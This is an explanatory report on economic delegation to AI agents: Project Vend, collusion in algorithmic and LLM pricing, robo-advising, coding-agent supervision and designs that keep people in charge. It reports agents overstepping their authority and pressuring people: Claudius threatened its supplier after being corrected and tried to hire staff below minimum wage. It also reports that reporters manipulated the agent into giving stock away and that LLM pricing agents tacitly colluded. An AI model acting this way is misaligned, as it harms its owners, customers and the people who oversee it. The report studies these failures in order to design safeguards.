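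Even a successful appeal is largely a transfer. If a household's bill falls by $300, local government must do without that money or collect it from other property owners. The appeal still has value if the original figure was wrong, since people in similar houses should pay similar tax. But officials have to read every appeal, so if a chatbot persuades many people to file weak ones, officials will have more work and everyone else who appeals will wait longer.

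### A shop run by an AI

In its longest trial, in 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, to have Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid bankruptcy, defined as a balance below zero.

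The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first phase. It chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler and filled the shelves. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claudius.

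The worst loss followed an employee's light-hearted request for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Other employees wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold many for less than it had paid. It also handed out discount codes to people who asked and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

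Claudius also lost sales through other mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

These errors affect total surplus differently. Ignoring the Irn-Bru offer wasted up to $85 that the shop and the customer could have shared. Selling a cube below cost moves money from the shop to the buyer, but it also reduces total surplus if the buyer values the cube at less than it cost the shop. For example, if the shop pays $100 for a cube and sells it for $80 to someone who values it at $90, the buyer gains $10, the shop loses $20 and total surplus falls by $10.

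Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. In this report's terms, Claudius was misaligned with its principal because it tended to side with the customer. A shopping agent with the same habit would favor sellers at its owner's expense.

At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When someone corrected it, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop, a threat that a real supplier might well have taken seriously. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal later that day, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

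Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran the shop using Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better software for tracking customers and could see what each item in stock had cost, browse supplier websites, and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits than before, but the quotes were more realistic.

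Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, setting targets and deciding financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its approval was a weak independent check. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, was more useful, partly because it had a clearly separate job.

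Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so their individual effects cannot be separated. Employees, who were the shop's customers, also grew tired of pressing for discounts. The trial had no shop with a human manager for comparison. The agents still needed a great deal of human help with deliveries and with getting out of trouble, and an ordinary owner would have to subtract the cost of that help before calling the shop profitable.

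Claudius had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check each purchase and could veto it. But Claudius could set prices and grant discounts on its own, so these checks could not stop it from selling the goods too cheaply.

Both agents missed legal problems in the second phase. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

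After employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic installed it in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and let reporters test the set-ups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

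## Observation: what systems already in use show

Some of the trials with real goods and money randomly assigned which agent each participant got. Systems in everyday use leave far larger records, but people and firms choose whether to use them to delegate. Those that delegate usually differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison can make a difference between the users look like an effect of the software.

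### How pricing software can keep prices high without an agreement

Two bicycle shops both charge $250, and each earns $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $230, it earns $700 that day and its rival earns $200. If the rival then matches the cut, both earn $350 a day for as long as the low prices last. The first shop gains $200 once and then loses $150 a day, so the cut loses money overall if the rival matches it for two days or more. Shops that can see each other's prices may therefore stay at $250 without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which mostly targets explicit agreements.

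Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge after each combination of last round's prices. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each round, the program updates the score for the price it has just charged:

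new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight on later profits. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the ones with the highest scores. They started with no information about the market, could not send messages and had no instruction to collude.

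The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>)

π is a seller's average profit, π<sub>N</sub> is its profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> is its profit if the sellers acted as a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the gain was between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained programs might not have learned that a price cut would raise their profits. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut left the undercutting seller worse off. When the researchers reduced δ, the weight placed on future profits, to 0.35, a future price war mattered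 much less and the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Both results fit collusion in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

The programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds at typical settings. A shop that changed its price every minute would need more than a year and a half to complete that many rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models skip the long training

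In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a shared simulated market. Each agent received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. The researchers instructed the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

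Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The table puts both studies on the same scale, using the average profits from a 2026 revision of Fish and colleagues' paper.

| Sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two Q-learning programs | 85% |
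| Three Q-learning programs | 64% |
| Four Q-learning programs | 56% |
| Two GPT-4 agents, "protect profit" wording | Close to 100% |
| Two GPT-4 agents, "undercutting sells more" wording | 55% |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents, "protect profit" wording | 43% |

The newer model, tested in February 2026, gained less than GPT-4 did with the same wording, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

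To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the concern about price wars in its notes was at least part of the cause.

A seller might not want the agent that keeps prices highest. When GPT-4 agents with the two wordings competed against each other, the one with the undercutting wording earned more. Each seller therefore has some reason to switch to that wording, which would lower prices, though not to the competitive level.

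A shopkeeper can't rule out collusion by asking the software about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. Collusion can also take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the market between them.

### Petrol stations: both rivals have to adopt

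Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the stations' price records to study how margins changed, a margin being the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel. No public list showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing, such as a station starting to change its prices much more often.

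In a working-paper version listed under Assad, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. In a later version, quoted by Harrington (2024), margins in markets with three stations rose only if all three adopted.

If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Most of that would be a transfer from drivers to stations, with some deadweight loss if people make fewer trips.

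Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest. An owner might install it because a new housing estate is bringing in more customers, in which case margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters to adopt the software widely, which make adoption more likely at each station for reasons that have little to do with local trade. This method would fail if brands made some other profitable change at the same time, such as starting a loyalty scheme. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without competitors and at stations whose rival had not adopted the software.

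The same pattern counts against the innocent explanation that the software is just better at predicting demand, since a station without competitors would benefit from that too. But the pattern doesn't show how the software kept prices up. The programs may have learned to avoid price wars, as in the simulations, or a developer may have designed a rule that worked well when rivals also used it. Harrington names one supplier, a2i Systems, whose software many German stations used.

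The evidence for other industries is thinner. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but firms with growing markups may also have had more money to spend on AI. Companies have also begun to use language models to set real prices. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, among those using generative AI for pricing.

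### Rents and the RealPage settlement

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the US government, the software used confidential data from competing landlords. When rivals use such a service, one supplier can see all their figures, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error.

Landlords who raise rents after adopting pricing software may be colluding, or they may have learned that they were charging too little. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found signs of both in US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns, as better-informed sellers would. But rents were also higher in areas where more landlords used it, which suggests collusion. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost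 the average tenant whose landlord used the software about $70 a month.

In November 2025, RealPage and the US Department of Justice announced a settlement of what Rico (2025) describes as a yearlong lawsuit. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' shared private data to recommend rents, and to end the market surveys that collected such data. It did not admit wrongdoing. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some of the data used to train the software must be at least a year old. The Department of Justice also required a court-appointed monitor. The terms last seven years, or four if the department decides supervision is no longer needed, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

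The settlement needed a judge's approval and left lawsuits by several states and a group of tenants unresolved. LivCor, one of the landlords in the case, has since received its own final consent judgment, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

One term requires RealPage to keep automatic acceptance of its recommended rents off unless a landlord chooses to turn it on. This restores the landlord's formal authority, but a landlord who clicks "accept" every time will charge the same rent as before. Another law firm, Morris, Manning & Martin, told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as usual.

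The settlement targets shared private data, so it would not stop software from watching rivals' public prices, which is all the simulated sellers needed. Regulators have at least warned companies not to blame their software. A Justice Department official said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

### Who gains from automated investment advice

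A seller that delegates pricing can gain directly at its customers' expense, but someone who delegates their investments can gain without anyone else losing, because much of the benefit comes from spreading risk.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The tool calculated a better-balanced portfolio from each client's holdings, and the client could approve the trades. Clients who had owned only a few stocks got more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Clients who were already well diversified gained much less and traded more, which usually means more fees for the broker. The tool also reduced common mistakes, such as selling winning stocks too early and holding on to losing ones.

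The arithmetic of diversification explains much of the difference. If each share's return has a standard deviation of σ, and any two shares have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of an equal mix of n shares is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With σ = 40% and ρ = 0.25, going from two shares to ten cuts the figure from about 32% to 23%. Going to twenty only cuts it to 21%.

Clients who adopted the tool had larger portfolios and traded more than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Comparing the same clients before and after adoption helps, but people may sign up after a bad year and then recover regardless of the tool. D'Acunto and colleagues also compared clients whom advisers reached in the brokerage's phone campaign with clients who didn't pick up, since whether someone answers on a given day is partly luck. The fall in risk is more convincing than the rise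 in returns, because it follows directly from what people held, while returns over a short period depend heavily on chance.

In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?*, Rossi and Utkus studied a large American service that combined software with human advisers. Its clients moved from individual shares and expensive funds to cheap index funds. Those who gained most had little investment experience, held a lot of cash or had traded heavily. As in the Indian study, delegating most helped the people who had been making the costliest mistakes.

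Language models can give similar advice without being built for it, but the early evidence comes from tests rather than investors' accounts. In 2023 Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich asked GPT-4 for portfolios to suit different investors. The portfolios' risk-adjusted past returns matched those of a professional benchmark, but the portfolios favoured the investor's home country and barely changed with how long they planned to invest. The test may also overstate GPT-4's skill, because its training data may have included information about those returns.

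### How users supervise a coding agent

The most detailed records of people supervising a general agent come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval by default before it runs commands or changes files, but users can let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how this choice changes as users gain experience.

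| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. In the first row, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, about 10. The 40% applies to users who had reached 750 sessions.

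Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may only replace refusals that beginners would make when asked for approval. The records also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

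The first row also doesn't prove that experience makes people more trusting. If 20 of 100 new users always let the agent approve its own actions, the other 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 quit, the share that always auto-approves rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would separate the effect of learning from the effect of people dropping out.

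Users can also start approving requests out of habit, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an approval rate of 93%. That rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if that share were harmless. To find out, we would need to know what share of the harmful requests users caught.

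On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches about 35% of the time, and to get approval for an action only 11% of the time. These questions return some of the residual control rights to the user, at least in cases the agent recognises as unclear.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at who made which decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Users with more expertise in the task handed over longer stretches of work. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's.

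Sessions with novices met the strictest test of success 15% of the time, versus 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate skill. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and broad type of occupation, so the gap isn't just due to experts choosing different tasks. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert, which would exaggerate the benefit of expertise.

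Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while e-commerce accounted for a few per cent at most. These figures depend on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people use its agents safely.

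### Shopping: many people ask, few let the agent pay

Shopping records show much less delegation. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026. *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes consumers who begin with AI but still decide for themselves whether to buy.

This fits the preference for advice over delegation in *Choose Your Agent*, but it doesn't prove that shoppers distrust agents, because some large shops block agents and several of the main ones need approval for every purchase. The count may also miss purchases that agents influenced, since a shopper may use an agent to compare products and then buy somewhere else by hand. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) finds that retailers can't link agents' visits to purchases.

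People who use a shopping assistant can differ considerably from those who don't. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such an assistant, examined 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, in the summer of 2025. About 6% had tried its assistant, Wendao, which answers questions and suggests products but leaves the booking to the customer. Adoption was higher among people over 50 (10.7%) than among those under 24 (4.6%), the reverse of the usual pattern for general AI tools.

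| Average over about two months | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes logged in | 797 | 355 |
| Searches | 150 | 67 |

Heavy users see the assistant's icon more often, so they have more chances to try it. These figures therefore don't prove that the assistant makes customers more engaged, though a company could easily present them that way. Yan and colleagues trained a model to identify adopters. With age, sex and similar traits, it scored 0.635, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding how much people used the platform raised the score to 0.962.

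The same problem affects comparisons of sales. Customers who went back and forth between the assistant and hotel searches placed an order in 43% of their shopping journeys, compared with 18% when they used only the assistant. Someone who has already decided to travel will probably search more, use the assistant more and book more. Yan and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and say that measuring the assistant's effect requires a design that separates it from differences in who chooses to use the assistant. Giving a random half of customers access to the assistant would do that.

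### From narrow algorithms to general agents

The pricing results carry over best to general agents, because Fish and colleagues have already reproduced them with language models. They apply where sellers can see each other's prices, face the same rivals repeatedly and care about later profits. An agent running a shop could meet all three conditions, but one selling a single used bicycle would not. General agents may also be able to talk to each other, which the simulated sellers could not do. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded by messaging each other.

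Real markets are less stable than the simulated ones, which can make collusion harder. When Calvano and colleagues had a seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60% and undercutting was profitable more often. Buyers' agents could make collusion harder or easier. If they all switched at once to the cheaper of the two bicycle shops, a price cut would win more customers. But if the rival's software matched the cut within a minute, the shop would have only that minute to profit from it.

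The benefits of automated investment advice are harder to transfer to general AI agents. Automated advice tools apply a well-understood formula to holdings for which they have complete data. A general agent told to "invest my savings sensibly" has to choose its own method and may lack information about the person's mortgage or retirement plans.

The coding records are also an uncertain guide to shopping. A programmer can run a test, find the agent's mistake and usually undo it, so an experienced user's trust is based on a lot of feedback. A shopper quickly finds out if a bicycle is the wrong size but, like the Haiku users in Project Deal, may not notice a poor price. After fifty purchases, a shopper could therefore have much less reason to trust an agent to act alone than a programmer has after fifty sessions.

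## Designs that keep people in charge

A shopper who can't tell from past purchases whether an agent got good prices can still limit what it does next. The shopper can make the agent ask before it acts, sign limits that shops and banks can check, or restrict what it passes to other agents. Platforms can change the rules agents trade under, and lawmakers can change what providers owe their users. Most of these designs exist only as specifications or proposals, so the case for them rests much more on argument than on evidence.

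### When an agent should ask

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share p of its purchases, and each mistake costs the buyer L. A buyer who checks an order first catches a share q of the mistakes, and checking takes time and attention worth c. Without checks, mistakes cost an average of pL per purchase. With checks they cost p(1 − q)L, plus c for the buyer's time. The agent should therefore ask when

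p × q × L > c, or equivalently L > c / (p × q)

The agent should ask the buyer to check a decision when a mistake would cost more than $100, assuming the agent errs 2% of the time, the buyer catches half the errors, and each check costs $1.

L is the loss from a mistake, which can be much less than the price. Buying a $1,000 bicycle from a shop with free returns may not need approval, but a $150 payment to a private seller may, because the buyer could lose the whole amount.

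The threshold rises quickly if the buyer stops paying attention:

| Share of mistakes the buyer catches | Ask when a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | $100 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 10% | $500 |
| 5% | $1,000 |

Asking for approval too often can lead buyers to approve by reflex. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month and each has a 2% chance of being a mistake. A mistake would cost $200 on ten of the orders and $20 on the other 90. If the agent asks only about the ten risky orders and the buyer catches half the mistakes, the checks save an average of $20 a month for $10 worth of attention. If it asks about all 100 and the buyer starts approving by reflex, the share caught might fall to 10%. The checks would then save only $7.60, including $4 on the risky orders. Reflex approval is quick, so each check might cost only 10 cents instead of $1, but 100 checks would still cost $10,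 which is more than they save.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), recommends that approval take more effort when the risk is higher. Routine steps would go through without interruption, while uncertain or important ones might require the person to give a reason for approving them. The proposal also warns against keeping a person in the process merely to take the blame. A buyer who approves 100 orders a month by reflex is close to that position.

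An agent that knows when it is unsure can ask less often and still catch more mistakes. If the chance of error is 2%, the agent shouldn't ask about a bicycle frame that would leave the buyer $35 worse off if it were the wrong choice. If the agent has only a vague idea of the buyer's height and puts the chance of error at 20%, the loss that justifies a question falls to $10, so it should ask. But Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident, so an agent may underestimate its chance of error just when a question would help most.

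q is the least certain number in the formula, and approval rates such as Claude Code's 93% don't measure it. A provider could measure q by occasionally inserting a mistake into an approval request and cancelling the order if the buyer missed it. Airport security tests its scanner operators similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Testing buyers this way would take some of their attention, but it would show when the agent was asking too often.

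PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new standard for software that records the terms an agent agreed to before buying and holds higher-risk choices until a person approves them. Someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but may still want to review a non-refundable booking before the agent accepts it.

### Signing the limits in advance

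Approval is little use to a buyer who wants the agent to act overnight, and it leaves the shop and the bank without proof of what the buyer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses both problems. Existing payment systems assume that a person starts each payment, and AP2's original summary argues that this makes it unclear whether an agent had authority to pay and who is liable.

Under AP2, the buyer signs mandates, digital documents whose cryptographic signatures show who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the buyer is getting, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.

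If the buyer is present, they sign the finished order. According to Eco, a payments company, the agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the buyer's payment details. That company verifies the mandate and returns a credential for this payment. The agent gives the shop the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop confirms that the order matches the one it created, then takes the payment. Both sides get receipts they can use in a dispute.

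A buyer who will be absent signs "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. The checkout side can list permitted shops and items. According to Eco, the payment side can set a budget, a date range, the permitted payees and cards, and how often the agent may repeat a purchase. A mandate for up to $60 of groceries a week, at most ten times, caps the buyer's loss at $600 however badly the agent chooses.

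According to PayPal's description of an earlier version of the protocol, the card issuer learns from the payment mandate that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

Mandates help with some of the ways a bicycle purchase can go wrong more than others:

| What happens | What the signed records can show |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $400 against a $250 limit | The payment exceeds what the buyer authorised |
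| The shop sends a different frame from the one ordered | The shop did not deliver what it agreed to |
| The agent buys a frame that is too small for $230 | The order met every limit the buyer signed |

The first case is better than the present situation because someone other than the agent checks the limit before the money moves. The third is no better, unless the buyer thought to sign for a frame size and the shop's listing included one. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) similarly argues that the records can show what each party saw but don't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) argues that authorizing an agent to spend does not authorize it to judge.

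AP2 supplies evidence to help payment networks establish liability for a mistake, according to its overview, but it doesn't determine who pays. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, under an earlier specification the loss was expected to fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its own decisive choices was wrong. That specification also distinguished bad choices the user had approved from those the user had not. Since software can't own money, a loss assigned to the agent would presumably fall on its provider.

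The evidence also has to reach the people who settle disputes. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical standard for chip cards, is developing a way to give the parties to a card payment that information (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

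Wider access could cost the buyer money if the shop learns the budget and raises its price to match. AP2 aims to show each party only the data it needs. The budget is part of the payment data, which the shop doesn't receive in the flow Eco describes for a buyer who is present. This separation matters even more when the buyer is absent, because nobody is there to refuse a price set just under the limit.

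Tomašev and colleagues identify two further gaps in AP2. It can't withhold payment until someone has confirmed that the agent did the job properly, and it has no built-in way to recover it afterwards. A buyer who needs either protection must get it from the shop, the card company or a separate escrow service.

### Passing on a task without passing on all the authority

An agent may hire other agents. Someone who gives an AI travel agent $2,000 for a holiday may not know that it uses a second agent to book flights, which uses a third to check fares. If each agent passes on all the access it was given, the fare checker has access to the full $2,000. Errors can also build up. If each of four agents in a chain has a 5% chance of misunderstanding its instructions, the chance that all four get them right is only 81%.

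Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent pass on only the permissions needed for its part of the task. They would use digital tokens to which any agent in the chain can add restrictions. The holiday might work like this:

| Agent | Permission |
|---|---|
| Travel agent | Spend up to $2,000 on this holiday |
| Flight agent | Spend up to $800 on flights between 3 and 10 July |
| Fare checker | Read fares, with no power to buy |

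If a malicious web page takes control of the fare checker, the attacker can read fares but can't spend anything. For riskier tasks, permissions would last only as long as the task. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation, or a sign of suspicious behaviour, would cancel its permissions throughout the chain.

Responsibility would run in the opposite direction, with the flight agent answering to the travel agent for the fare checker's work and the travel agent answering to the traveller for everything. Each agent would check the work of the one it hired and pass on a signed report. Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. The traveller then doesn't have to audit agents they don't know about, such as the fare checker.

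A promise to accept liability is useful only if whoever makes it can pay. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to do the job. In one of their examples, an agent bids about $5 for a task and posts a bond of 50 cents. That could discourage frivolous bids, but it wouldn't compensate the buyer who is $35 worse off with a small bicycle. For larger tasks, somebody would have to set the bond according to the harm the agent could do, or require insurance.

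The proposal contains no experiment and no estimate of what the checks would cost. Checks take time and computing power, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that small, low-risk tasks may not justify them. They also worry that poorer users will rely on agents that skip the checks to keep prices low. They propose a minimum safety standard for everyone and compulsory checks for financial transactions. Such a standard would raise the price of the cheapest agents, so some people would pay for protection they would rather do without.

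### Letting an agent earn more authority

A new agent's error rate is unknown, so a fixed approval threshold will be too loose for an unreliable agent or too strict for a reliable one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with little track record low spending caps and compulsory oversight, then relaxing both as evidence of reliability builds up.

The approval formula shows how slowly this should happen. If an agent's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes n purchases without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance falls below 5%, a clean record of n purchases rules out an error rate of p with 95% confidence. The last column again assumes that the buyer catches half the mistakes and each check costs $1.

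| Purchases in a row without a mistake | Error rate ruled out | Ask when a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% or higher | $20 |
| 149 | 2% or higher | $100 |
| 299 | 1% or higher | $200 |

Someone who makes five purchases a month would need about two and a half years to reach the second row. A provider with millions of users could collect that much evidence in minutes, but its average error rate may be wrong for a person with unusual tastes. Providers that pool records are also tempted to count only the mistakes that customers report, which leaves out overpayments that customers don't notice.

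An agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate credentials for different skills instead of a single score. Three hundred successful orders of paper towels would then not count toward a credential for choosing houses. An update to the agent's model should reset at least part of the record, since updates can change what an agent buys.

Dixon's adaptive rule gives the AI more or less weight in a decision as evidence of its reliability changes. It is one of the few designs for keeping people in charge that anyone has compared with alternatives. Dixon tested the rule in simulations and on historical market data, and describes its investment performance as competitive. The claim that it was the best general-purpose rule rests on a broader score that also counts governance risk. An organisation that cares mainly about returns might therefore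 gain little by choosing it over a simpler rule, which would also be easier to explain to the people it governs.

### Matching people from a written description

So far, these designs limit an agent acting for one person. When many agents compete for the same thing, limiting each one separately doesn't prevent the crowding they can cause. One solution is to charge for attention. Another is to have a central system assign the options so that agents don't have to compete for them.

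Central matching usually requires people to rank every option, which few can do well. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 online workers to rank 50 possible tasks, which started in random order. Fully sorting such a list takes at least 39 moves on average, but the lists people submitted were only about 19 moves away from the starting order. People placed their favourites carefully and left many of the other tasks where they were. MBA students ranking 31 projects did something similar, even though the ranking decided what they would work on all semester.

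Each worker also wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, and a language model used it to score every task from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 means that the person would be equally happy with that task or with a 70% chance of their favourite and a 30% chance of their least favourite. Unlike rankings, these scores show how strongly someone prefers one task to another. Suppose two people both score task A at 1, but the first scores task B at 0.9 and the second scores it at 0.2. Giving A to the second person and B to the first produces a total of 1.9, while the reverse produces only 1.2.

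Rusak and colleagues then simulated markets of 50 people and compared three ways of assigning tasks:

- People take turns in random order, and each gets the best remaining task on their own ranking.
- Each person applies for one task, and a lottery settles any clash.
- Each person has an equal budget of artificial money to buy chances at tasks, with the language model's scores determining what they buy.

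Two days later, 704 of the workers returned and chose among the tasks that the three methods had assigned them, without knowing which method had produced each one. When people wanted different things, the single application did best, with about 45% of choices. When many wanted the same tasks, its share fell to around 30%, the AI-based method's share rose substantially, and the random-order method, which used people's own rankings, came first.

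Rusak and colleagues' results support the claim that AI-based matches become more attractive as competition increases, but not their stronger conclusion that people prefer these matches when competition is heavy. The experiment also changed the source of the preferences and the assignment method together, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI descriptions may have a larger advantage when there are hundreds of options, too many to rank by hand. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes newer work by the same researchers, which found that people's ranking effort levels off as lists grow towards 100 options, while descriptions continue to work well.

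Central matching isn't always better than search. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, central matching did better when each message took up a lot of attention, because it needed fewer messages. Search could do better when messages took little attention or preferences were hard to put into words, since customers could refine their wishes as they went along.

### Rules that reward honest reports

A central system needs honest information. A market rule is incentive compatible if participants do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values a bicycle at $300 should bid $300. If the next bid is $240, the buyer pays $240 whether they bid $250 or $300. Bidding less than $300 wouldn't reduce the price they pay if they win, but it could lose them the bicycle at a price they would have accepted.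 Bidding more than $300 would change the result only by making them pay more than the bicycle is worth to them.

Incentive compatibility also helps people stay in control, because they can check a truthful report. A buyer can read "comfort matters twice as much as price" and say whether it is right. If the rule rewards false reports, a loyal agent might claim that the buyer cares only about price, and the buyer could not easily tell whether the claim was a tactic or a misunderstanding.

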